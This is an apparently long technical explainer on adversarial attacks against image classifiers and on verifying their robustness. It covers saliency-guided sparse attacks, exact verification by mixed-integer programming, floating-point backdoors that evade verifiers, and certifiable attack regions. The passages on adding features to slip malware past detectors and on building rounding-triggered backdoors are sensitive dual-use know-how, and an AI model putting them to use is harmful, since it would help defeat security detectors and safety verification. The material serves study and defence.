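A black-box attacker can't compute JSMA's map, but may still be able to guess which part of a picture matters. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate network, which takes only the picture as input, to find the main object. The method relies on the observation that the main object roughly coincides with the pixels that influence a classifier most.

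The attack divides a 256 × 256 image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and keeps only the parts that lie on the object. It tries raising and lowering each block by 0.05, picks the block whose change does most to cause an error, and splits it into smaller blocks. It then tests reversing the direction of the change in each smaller block, continues inside the best one, and backtracks to the next best when no smaller block helps.

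With up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack fooled an ImageNet network on 92.4% of photographs and changed 3.4% of the pixels. Square Attack, a random search that can change the whole picture, succeeded on 99.6% and changed 99% of the pixels. When Dai and colleagues restricted Square Attack to the object, it succeeded on 96.0% and changed 34.3%.

The saliency map contributes less to this result than the attack's name suggests. Dai and colleagues ran the same block search on 1,000 images with different restrictions:

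| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block search on the object | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.8% |
| Block search on the whole image | 95.5% | 2,563 | 4.2% |
| Block search off the object | 78.2% | 3,128 | 6.5% |
| Greedy search on the object | 56.0% | 2,727 | 4.7% |

Using the saliency map to restrict the search to the object reduced the number of queries by about a quarter and lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. Replacing the greedy search with the block search raised the success rate by 37.6 points. The map also improved a computed score of visible distortion from 16.35 to 12.88 (lower is better). On most photographs, the attack could fool the network without changing the object.

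### Does concentrating the change help?

Two preprints from October 2026, which share two authors, test how much an L1 attack gains by concentrating its change on a few components.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single component. In the three-component example, the smallest L1 change is 0.5, all on the first component. With a cap of 0.3, the attacker also has to change the second component, and the total rises by 13%, to about 0.57. Shirian and colleagues asked whether spreading the change requires a similar increase in real attacks.

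They ran three L1 attacks on six standard networks. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under a cap of 32/255 or less. With caps chosen this way, the median attack kept 97% of its success, and the largest change to any component fell by 80%. On an ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 reduced one attack's success only from 89.0% to 85.0%. The L1 budget there was 20, enough to change 20 components over their full range without the cap. With the cap, an attacker has to change at least 1,275 components to use the whole budget.

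The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues let FMN finish and then trimmed its largest changes to a cap of 16/255, its success rate on CIFAR-10 images was 3.8%, 88 percentage points lower than when it applied the cap throughout the search.

The uncapped attacks didn't always perform as well as they could have, which makes the capped ones look better by comparison. On another ImageNet network, one attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any adversarial example allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so the uncapped search must have failed to find some.

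The same attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, even the loosest (64/255), against two networks adversarially trained to resist L∞ changes. Against a network trained to resist L1 changes, it could be capped at 32/255 without losing more than 5%.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) tested ten combinations of network and dataset, all with networks trained to resist attack, and found that guiding the change towards important pixels helped. The change could average 4/255 per component and reach about 12/255 on any one, so using the full budget meant changing roughly a third of the components. The attack computes a saliency map once, from the gradient of the true class's logit at the original image, and scales it to an average of 1. It can change any pixel, but it adds a reward for change where the map is above 1 and a penalty where it is below 1.

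The guided attack beat the best of three unguided attacks on every network, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. It put 19–30% of the change on the most important tenth of the image, compared with about 11% for the unguided attacks.

But part of the gain has nothing to do with saliency. The table gives success rates when Shirian and Vadaei altered the map.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
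| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Real | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map contains no information about which pixels matter, yet it produced 31% to 43% of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, even a map that favoured the least important pixels did as well as a shuffled one. Unevenness itself seems to help these attacks, which otherwise spread their changes almost uniformly. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that an existing attack designed for L1, adapted to their limits, is still stronger than theirs. That attack has no separate saliency map, because it adjusts how many components it changes as it runs.

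### Inputs that can't change by a small amount

All these attacks on images can set a pixel to almost any value. A malware detector may describe a program as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program requests some permission or calls some function. A value of 0.5 has no meaning in such a list, and changing a 1 to a 0 may remove something the program needs. An attacker can avoid this by only adding features. A change is valid if the program still runs and does its harmful work, and if the attacker can build a file with the new list of features.

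JSMA's increasing map suits this case. With a step of +1, it switches features from 0 to 1, and the attacker can exclude any feature that would be unsafe to add. Attacks such as σ-zero pass through intermediate values and would need to round those values, which can undo the misclassification. Allowing only additions can also make success impossible if all the permitted additions together are not enough to change the label.

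An attacker who targets a text classifier has to replace whole words, because the classifier turns each word into a list of numbers and a slightly different list usually doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker can rank the words by deleting each in turn and recording how far the true class's probability falls. The attacker then tries substitutes for the highest-ranked words until the label changes. A change is valid if the text still reads naturally and a reader would put it in the same class.

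The most salient word may be the wrong one to replace. In "the plot is not clever", deleting "not" probably has the largest effect on a classifier of review sentiment, but it also reverses the meaning. Replacing "clever" with "smart" keeps the meaning and may be enough to change the classification. A useful ranking of words therefore has to consider how much the available substitutes can change the classifier's output, much as Taylor JSMA considers how far each pixel's value can still change.

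### JSMA and its successors on the same network

Croce and Hein ran JSMA and several later attacks on the same networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. One of these attacks, the Pointwise Attack, starts from a misclassified image and restores pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified. It uses neither gradients nor a saliency map.

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: average pixels changed | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average pixels changed |
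|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.9 | 100% | 54.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 87.9% | 46.0 | 100% | 16.6 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.4 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Pointwise Attack | 92.35% | 8.8 | 100% | 4.6 |
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 9.2 | 99.56% | 2.75 |

The two attacks that don't use gradients changed the fewest pixels. JSMA's figures probably exaggerate its disadvantage, because it aims at a particular class while CornerSearch accepts any wrong class. On the MNIST network that Wiyatno and Xu attacked, JSMA needed far fewer pixels to reach the easiest target. The success rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack also looks too low, since they reported 100% on MNIST.

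Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with SparseFool on larger photographs, using 89 from ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. When each attack could change up to 100 of the 50,176 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of the photographs and SparseFool on 49.4%, but CornerSearch took about 55 times as long. Without that limit, SparseFool succeeded on every photograph.

Gradient attacks can also make a network look much more robust than it is. On an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity changes, SparseFool and a version of PGD adapted to L0, both gradient attacks, left 96% and 60% of digits correctly classified, while CornerSearch left none correctly classified with the same limit of 15 changed pixels.

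A sparse attack on images therefore doesn't need JSMA's map, and the best results in this comparison came from attacks that tested changes instead of computing gradients. σ-zero came later and does use gradients, so the comparison doesn't settle whether they are a worse guide in general. The minimum-norm attacks that Cinà and colleagues compared with σ-zero include SparseFool and FMN, but not JSMA or CornerSearch. They report that σ-zero beat SparseFool, which suggests it would beat JSMA too, but the two comparisons used different networks and counted changes differently. σ-zero treats each colour value as a separate component, so one pixel changed by CornerSearch could count as three components. Neither comparison includes Maximal, weighted or Taylor JSMA, and neither covers malware or text, where it is an advantage that JSMA switches a component fully on.

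## Can it be proved that no smaller change would work?

To prove that no closer adversarial example exists, a verifier has to account for every input within some distance, which is far too many to test one at a time. A complete verifier can do this for a ReLU network because the network is linear as long as the same neurons stay switched on. The verifier represents the network as linear constraints with an on/off choice for each neuron, then either finds a combination of choices that allows an error or proves that none does.

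### Writing a neuron as four inequalities

Take a neuron that receives a weighted sum z and outputs y = max(z, 0). Suppose that, for all inputs within the distance in question, z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent this neuron with a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

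y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With l = −2 and u = 3, the last two inequalities become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). If a = 0, y must be 0, and y ≥ z means z isn't positive. If a = 1, y must equal z, and y ≥ 0 means z isn't negative. The inequalities therefore reproduce the neuron exactly.

The weighted sums, the limits on pixel values and an L-infinity budget are already linear. Adding the condition that a particular wrong class scores higher than the true one gives a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can search for a solution.

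These solvers first let each a take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then describe the same triangle that Wong and Kolter use for certified training. At z = 0 the triangle allows outputs up to 1.2, although the real neuron outputs 0. If even this looser problem contains no error, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver sets one a to 0 and then to 1, and works on the two cases separately.

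Tight bounds save a lot of computation. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. These neurons, which Tjeng and colleagues call stable, need no on/off choice. Bounds also matter for unstable neurons. In the example, using −3 and 3 instead of −2 and 3 would still be correct, but the looser problem would then allow outputs up to 1.5 at z = 0. When Tjeng and colleagues made their bounds symmetric in this way on an MNIST network, the average time per digit rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes, mostly because computing the bounds took longer.

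### Bisecting with proofs

Consider a network with one input component that may take any value. If the component changes by δ, the true class leads by

1 − 2δ − 8 · max(−δ − 0.1, 0).

At the original input, δ = 0 and the lead falls as δ increases. A gradient attack therefore increases δ and reaches the boundary at δ = 0.5. If δ decreases instead, the lead first rises to 1.2, but then the neuron switches on and the lead falls to zero at δ = −0.3. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has size 0.3, but the attack finds one of size 0.5.

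A complete verifier can find the smallest change that causes an error by bisection. The upper limit starts at 0.5, the size of the change found by the attack, and the lower limit starts at 0. The verifier first checks whether any change of at most 0.25 causes an error. In this range, the lead is 1 − 2δ with the neuron off, which is at least 0.5, and 1.8 + 6δ with the neuron on, which is at least 0.3. The lead is positive in both cases, so no error is possible and the lower limit rises to 0.25.

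| Distance tested | Smallest lead, neuron off | Smallest lead, neuron on | Result | Minimum now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No error possible | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.45 | Error found | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.375 | −0.075 | Error found | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 0.4375 | 0.1125 | No error possible | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

Nine tests bring the upper and lower limits to within 0.001 of each other. The upper limit comes with an actual adversarial example, and there is a proof that no change smaller than the lower limit works.

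Each test in the bisection covers every input within a given distance of the original. An error within that distance is also within any larger one, so as the distance grows, the result changes only once, from "no error possible" to "error found". Label-only attacks also use bisection, but they test single points along a line and can miss a closer error.

The solver can also minimise the distance directly, without bisection. For L1, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable for each component, require it to be at least as large as both the change in that component and the negative of that change, and minimise the sum of these variables. L1, L2 and L-infinity need no on/off variables beyond those for the network. L0 would need one more for each component to record whether it changed, which adds 784 for an image of a digit.

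### How close a gradient attack came

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, describes an earlier complete verifier. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that it lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, and fixes the inconsistencies as it progresses. In many cases it never has to treat a neuron's "on" and "off" states separately. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse.

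Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how much larger the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack are than the true minimum. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They aimed each of ten digits at the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 runs. The attack supplied the first adversarial example for each run, and bisection then narrowed the limits on the minimum until they were within 0.001 of each other or time ran out. They repeated the runs on an adversarially trained version of the network. The table gives averages over the runs that finished.

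| Network and norm | Runs finished | Change found by the attack | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Under L-infinity, the proved minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's change on both networks. Carlini and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks produce nearly optimal results. But the finished runs on the ordinary network were not typical. The attack's change averaged 0.063 over all 90 runs, which implies an average of about 0.078 for the 52 that didn't finish. Nobody knows how much larger than the minimum the attack's change was in those cases.

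The L1 runs took longer partly because Carlini and colleagues encoded the distance by writing the absolute value of each change d as max(2d, 0) − d. This encoding in effect added 784 neurons to a network with 72.

In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack had got stuck in a local minimum, often because the gradient at first led away from the closest adversarial example. When Carlini and colleagues took a small step from the original image towards the proved minimum and restarted the attack from there, gradient descent found that minimum. Random steps didn't help much. An attack that did badly for one target class also tended to do badly for others. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, for example, the proved minima were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's results.

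### Testing a defence with proofs

Exact minima make it possible to test a defence without relying on any attack. For the 35 L-infinity runs that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can change that result.

Using the attack alone would have led to nearly the same conclusion, since the average size of the changes it found rose from 0.042 to 0.18. This supports using strong gradient attacks to evaluate adversarial training, at least on a small network. It doesn't support using them on defences that hide gradients, where the smallest change an attack finds can be much larger than the smallest one that works.

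Adversarial training didn't help every digit. In 7 of the 35 cases, the smallest change that caused a misclassification shrank, by 12.8% on average. Testing a defence on only a few images could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about it.

The adversarially trained network was also much easier to verify, which Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain. They checked whether fewer of its neurons switched on or off between the original and the adversarial example, but found no significant difference. This count leaves out neurons that could switch elsewhere in the region, and Tjeng and colleagues found that those matter a great deal to how hard a network is to verify.

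### Why the problem is hard in general

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so the 72 hidden neurons in that small network allow up to 2⁷² on/off combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹. Verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them individually, but no known algorithm does this quickly for every network.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. One way to see why is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem.

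Each input component stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(x₂ − x₁ − x₃, 0) outputs 1 if the example clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so this output reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. For each variable x it adds

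max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that worked quickly on every ReLU network would solve every such puzzle quickly too.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition for verifiers uses 100 networks built on this principle. Half of the puzzles have solutions, and the organisers know in advance which ones do, so they can catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

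If a verifier returns an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running it through the network, but confirming a report that none exists may require repeating much of the verifier's work.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that mixed-integer linear programming solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

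### From 72 neurons to 100,000

Tjeng and colleagues found minimum changes on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They also applied their verifier, MIPVerify, to much larger networks with fixed L-infinity budgets. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, MIPVerify determined for every digit whether a change within a budget of 0.1 could cause misclassification. It took an average of 3.5 seconds per digit and found an exact error of 4.38%. The table compares exact errors with the results of an attack and with earlier certificates for networks of the same design trained for different budgets.

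| L-infinity budget | Error under PGD attack | Exact error | Earlier proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At the largest budget, the attack missed adversarial examples for almost one digit in ten. It was most likely to miss one when the smallest change that causes a misclassification was close to the budget, and so only a small part of the allowed region contained errors.

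The largest network in these tests had 107,496 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, MIPVerify ran out of time on only 0.31% of them. But this network misclassified 73% of unaltered photographs, so most images needed no proof.

The number of neurons was a poor guide to how long verification took. Two of the MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 neurons. The one with certified training averaged 121 unstable neurons within the budget and took 3.5 seconds per digit, while the adversarially trained one averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Another network with certified training had ten times as many neurons, but only 312 were unstable, and it took 46 seconds. Certified training therefore makes exact verification easier as well as improving the approximate certificates.

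### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends MIPVerify's encoding to several images at once. Its verifier, BaVerLy, groups images that switch on similar neurons and tries to verify the whole group together from an intermediate layer onwards. If that fails, it removes one suspicious image, analyses it separately and continues with the rest. This made verification 2.3 times faster on average for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and in the best case cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

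Many current verifiers use a form of branch and bound designed for neural networks. They quickly calculate bounds on the outputs, and if these don't settle the question, they split the problem and calculate tighter bounds for each part. A split may fix an unstable neuron as on or off, or divide the range of inputs in two. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, works this way. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams for that year. In 2026, 11 teams submitted tools.

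The competition's networks vary widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Input components | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average |

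These are the problems the organisers set, and a tool may leave many of them unanswered. Size alone is also a poor measure of difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change and others allow all of them to. The transformers are small because the team that proposed them reduced the number of layers and attention heads, as this architecture is hard to verify.

A verifier can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with 10,000 images each. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image and left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, or about 5%.

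Undecided images can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The first network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the second's between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

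### What if the deployed network calculates differently?

Proofs of this kind usually treat the weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers therefore prove things about a different network from the one people use.

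In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of the terms also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Software and hardware often reorder additions to run faster, and the order may vary from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors. A "detector" neuron adds up weights chosen so that its output depends on the precision or the order of addition. Other inserted neurons use this output to switch the network between normal and wrong answers. They put these detectors into the MNIST network whose exact error at a budget of 0.1 was 4.38%.

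The altered network classified 98.11% of digits correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. With one detector, running the network on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library gave 0.11% accuracy for one image at a time and 98.11% for batches of ten, although the weights and images were the same.

They then ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and versions of CROWN, on the first 100 test digits. A correct verifier should have certified none of these digits, since the network could misclassify each one in some environment. All eight missed the backdoor triggered by a change in precision and the hardest of the three triggered by the order of addition. They all caught the easiest of those three.

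The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it again. Computing this from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, each 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0, which triggers the wrong answers. None of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried used such an order. They argue that verifiers should still detect this backdoor, because it is very hard to know every order a complex system might use.

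More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. It would, however, solve the problem Zombori and colleagues demonstrated in 2021 with a network designed to cause numerical errors in the verifier itself. MIPVerify was vulnerable to that attack too.

The experiment involves sabotage by someone who knows how the network will run, so it doesn't show that proofs about ordinary networks are often wrong. Without a backdoor, rounding normally changes the outputs only slightly and matters mainly near a decision boundary, which is where a minimal adversarial example always lies. An attacker can test that example on the deployed network and move it slightly further past the boundary if necessary. But running the example can't confirm the proof that no other example is closer to the original input. A verifier could require the true class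 to lead by a small margin, which would allow for ordinary rounding errors but not for a backdoor that changes the outputs completely.

Szász and colleagues identify a case where existing methods could work, though they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. If the deployed network always uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition, a verifier that calculates its bounds the same way can give a valid proof. If the order varies, the verifier must find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is itself NP-hard. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but the experiment didn't include it.

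The 2026 competition also changed its rules on numerical errors. Earlier editions accepted adversarial examples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove that no adversarial example existed while another received credit for finding one. Now the organisers run every example in a fixed software environment, and the example's input must meet the limits exactly. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the example doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that examples very close to a boundary could still get a different result on another system.

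## Can a whole set of inputs be guaranteed to fool a network?

An attack that finds the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification leaves the input at the decision boundary, where almost any further change can undo the error. Such a change can happen when saving the image rounds its pixel values, when compression alters them, or when a defence adds noise.

In the linear example with weights (4, −3, 0) and a margin of 2, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary has length 0.4. Gaussian noise added to the changed input is as likely to move the score back across the boundary as further past it, so the network classifies half of all noisy copies correctly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per component, the attacker has to go 1.28 standard deviations past the boundary for the network to misclassify 90% of the copies, which increases the length of the change to about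 0.53.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* that this fragility can make an attack detectable. They tested feature squeezing, a defence that modifies an image and flags it if the network's output changes. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the defence scored 0.38 on Carlini and Wagner's examples and 0.26 on examples further from the boundary. Both scores are worse than guessing, so they are weak evidence for this suggestion.

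An attacker who wants more than one fragile example can look for a region where the network provably misclassifies every point. The attacker can also look for a noise distribution whose samples fool the network with at least a stated probability.

### Shrinking a box until the proof succeeds

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, find such regions with a method called PARADE:

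1. Run ordinary attacks many times and fit a box around the adversarial examples they find. For pixel changes, this took 5,000 examples per box.
2. Run a verifier on the box. It returns a linear function that is never larger than the target class's true lead over its rivals. If this function is positive throughout the box, the network gives every point the target label and the search is over.
3. Otherwise, cut away part of the box where the function is lowest, keeping the total width of the sides as large as possible. Then return to step 2.

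In the linear example, suppose the attacks find the changes (0.2, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.1, −0.5), which both gain 2.3. The box around them also contains changes that raise the first component by 0.2 and lower the second by 0.1, and these gain only 1.1 instead of the required 2. PARADE therefore requires the first component to rise by at least 0.425. Every point in the remaining box gains at least 2, and the other two components keep their full ranges. Moving every side inwards by the same amount would also work, but it would leave less than a sixth of this volume.

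With a deep network, the verifier's function is pessimistic, but it usually becomes more accurate as the box shrinks. Removing the whole shortfall at once would discard too much of the box, so PARADE leaves a fraction c of the shortfall after each round. In one test on digits, raising c from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the average time from 264 to 871 seconds, but PARADE found 44 of a possible 46 regions instead of 25.

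Any region that PARADE returns comes with a proof that every input in it fools the network, but the method can also stop without finding such a region. Dimitrov and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a proof shrinks exponentially if the verifier's bounds never get worse on a smaller box. Most practical verifiers, including the one they used, don't always meet this condition.

The table gives their results for pixel changes under an L-infinity budget. It compares PARADE with a version that moves every side by the same amount, and counts a region only if it contains more than 1,000 images.

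| Network | Neurons | Budget | Regions found by PARADE | Median images per region | Regions found by uniform shrinking | Median images per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 0.045 | 53 of 53 | 10¹²¹ | 41 | 10²⁴ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.12 | 32 of 32 | 10⁴⁹⁴ | 31 | 10³³⁹ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.05 | 28 of 29 | 10¹³⁷ | 15 | 10⁹ |
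| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 0.006 | 44 of 44 | 10⁴⁸⁶ | 28 | 10³⁶⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 36 of 36 | 10⁵⁷³ | 26 | 10³⁸⁰ |

PARADE took about two minutes to generate a region on the large CIFAR-10 network. Its near-perfect success rate covers only images on which an ordinary attack had already succeeded, because PARADE needs a successful attack as its starting point. Across the five networks, 109 of the 414 correctly classified images met this condition.

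### How 10⁵⁷³ images fit into a narrow box

The number of images in a box is the product of the number of values each component can take, so it becomes enormous even if every range is tiny. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the budget of 0.008 is about two of the 256 levels in an image file, so each component can take at most five values. If 1,904 of the 3,072 components can each take two neighbouring values and the others are fixed, the box contains about 10⁵⁷³ images. Up to 10²¹⁴⁷ images fit within the full budget, so the box contains only a minute fraction of them.

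The widths also vary between pixels. In a region of 10²⁸⁴ images of a 5 that a network labels as 3, the pixels with the widest ranges are on the digit, but many background pixels near the edges can also vary a lot. Maximising the total width can leave a few pixels with only one permitted value. If noise or compression changes one of those pixels, the image leaves the region and the proof no longer applies, although the network may still misclassify it. Rounding is easier to deal with, because the attacker can choose an image in the region whose pixels already have whole-number levels.

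### Rotating and scaling the image

A box of pixel values can't describe changes like rotation well, so for these PARADE looks for a box of three or four settings, such as angle and scale. The verifier computes a region containing every image these settings can produce and checks the whole region.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on nine combinations of network and geometric change, some of which also varied brightness and contrast. They used networks with certified training because ordinary ones were too sensitive to geometric changes. PARADE found regions in 356 of 392 cases, with average times ranging from 6 to 25 minutes. A method that divided the original box into more parts but didn't shrink them found them in 33.

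For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2.5 degrees, scaled by up to 10% and sheared by up to 2%, the median region contained at least 10⁵⁹⁹ images. But this count includes images that no combination of these three changes would produce.

A proof can reveal parts of a region where the attack fails that sampling misses. In 2018, Anish Athalye and others introduced a method for making adversarial examples that survive rotation and similar changes. It checks a region by testing random samples. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted the method and obtained 24 regions in which the network misclassified 95.5% of samples on average. They then tested a small box in the corner of each region nearest the original image, a tenth as wide as the region in each of the three settings. In 14 of the 24 corners, the network misclassified fewer than half the samples, and in 9 it misclassified none. Each corner makes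 up a thousandth of its region's volume, so failures there hardly affect the average.

PARADE's main limitation is scale. It depends on verifiers that Dimitrov and colleagues say can't yet handle networks and datasets such as ImageNet.

### Turning randomised smoothing round

Randomised smoothing is normally used as a defence. It certifies that the most frequent answer on noisy copies of an input stays the same within some radius of the input. If that answer is wrong, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer throughout the radius.

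Dimitrov and colleagues used this radius to measure how strong an attack is. The radius for the midpoints of PARADE's regions was two to six times the average for the individual attacks used to build those regions. The comparison favours PARADE somewhat, because they chose the noise level that gave PARADE the largest radius and used it for every method.

Hong and colleagues apply the mathematics of smoothing to an ordinary network from the attacker's side. Their "certifiable attack" looks for a centre x′ such that the network misclassifies x′ plus random noise with probability at least p. It needs only the network's labels. The attack submits noisy copies of a candidate centre, counts the errors, and computes a lower limit q that the true error probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If q is above p, it can move the centre towards the original image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation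 σ, the new centre still meets the guarantee after any shift δ with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ σ · (Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose σ = 0.25, p = 90%, and the network misclassifies 990 of 1,000 noisy copies. The lower limit q is then about 97.6%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the centre can move by 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.17, in any direction. The attack then re-estimates q and repeats the process.

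The bound holds because, among classifiers with the same starting error probability, the shift reduces that probability most when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. With such a boundary, an error probability of 97.6% means that the centre is 1.98σ past it, and moving back to 1.28σ reduces the probability to 90%.

The number of noisy copies limits what an attacker can certify. With 50 copies, q is at most 87%, even if the network misclassifies all of them. To certify 90%, the attacker needs at least 66 copies, all of them misclassified.

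### The size of the noise

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and LibriSpeech, a set of speech recordings. The table gives results for p = 90%. "Images certified" is the share of images for which the attack found a distribution with this guarantee.

| σ | CIFAR-10: images certified | CIFAR-10: L2 size of the change | CIFAR-10: centre's distance from the original | ImageNet: images certified | ImageNet: L2 size of the change |
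|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.17% | 7.39 | 3.96 | 99.80% | 41.80 |
| 0.25 | 91.21% | 12.95 | 2.34 | 99.60% | 87.47 |
| 0.50 | 90.00% | 19.41 | 0.43 | 100% | 135.47 |

Most of the change is noise. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the centre is only 0.43 from the original, so the guarantee holds mainly because the network can't classify very noisy pictures. Raising p from 50% to 95% at σ = 0.25 increased the total change only from 12.65 to 13.09, because the noise was already large.

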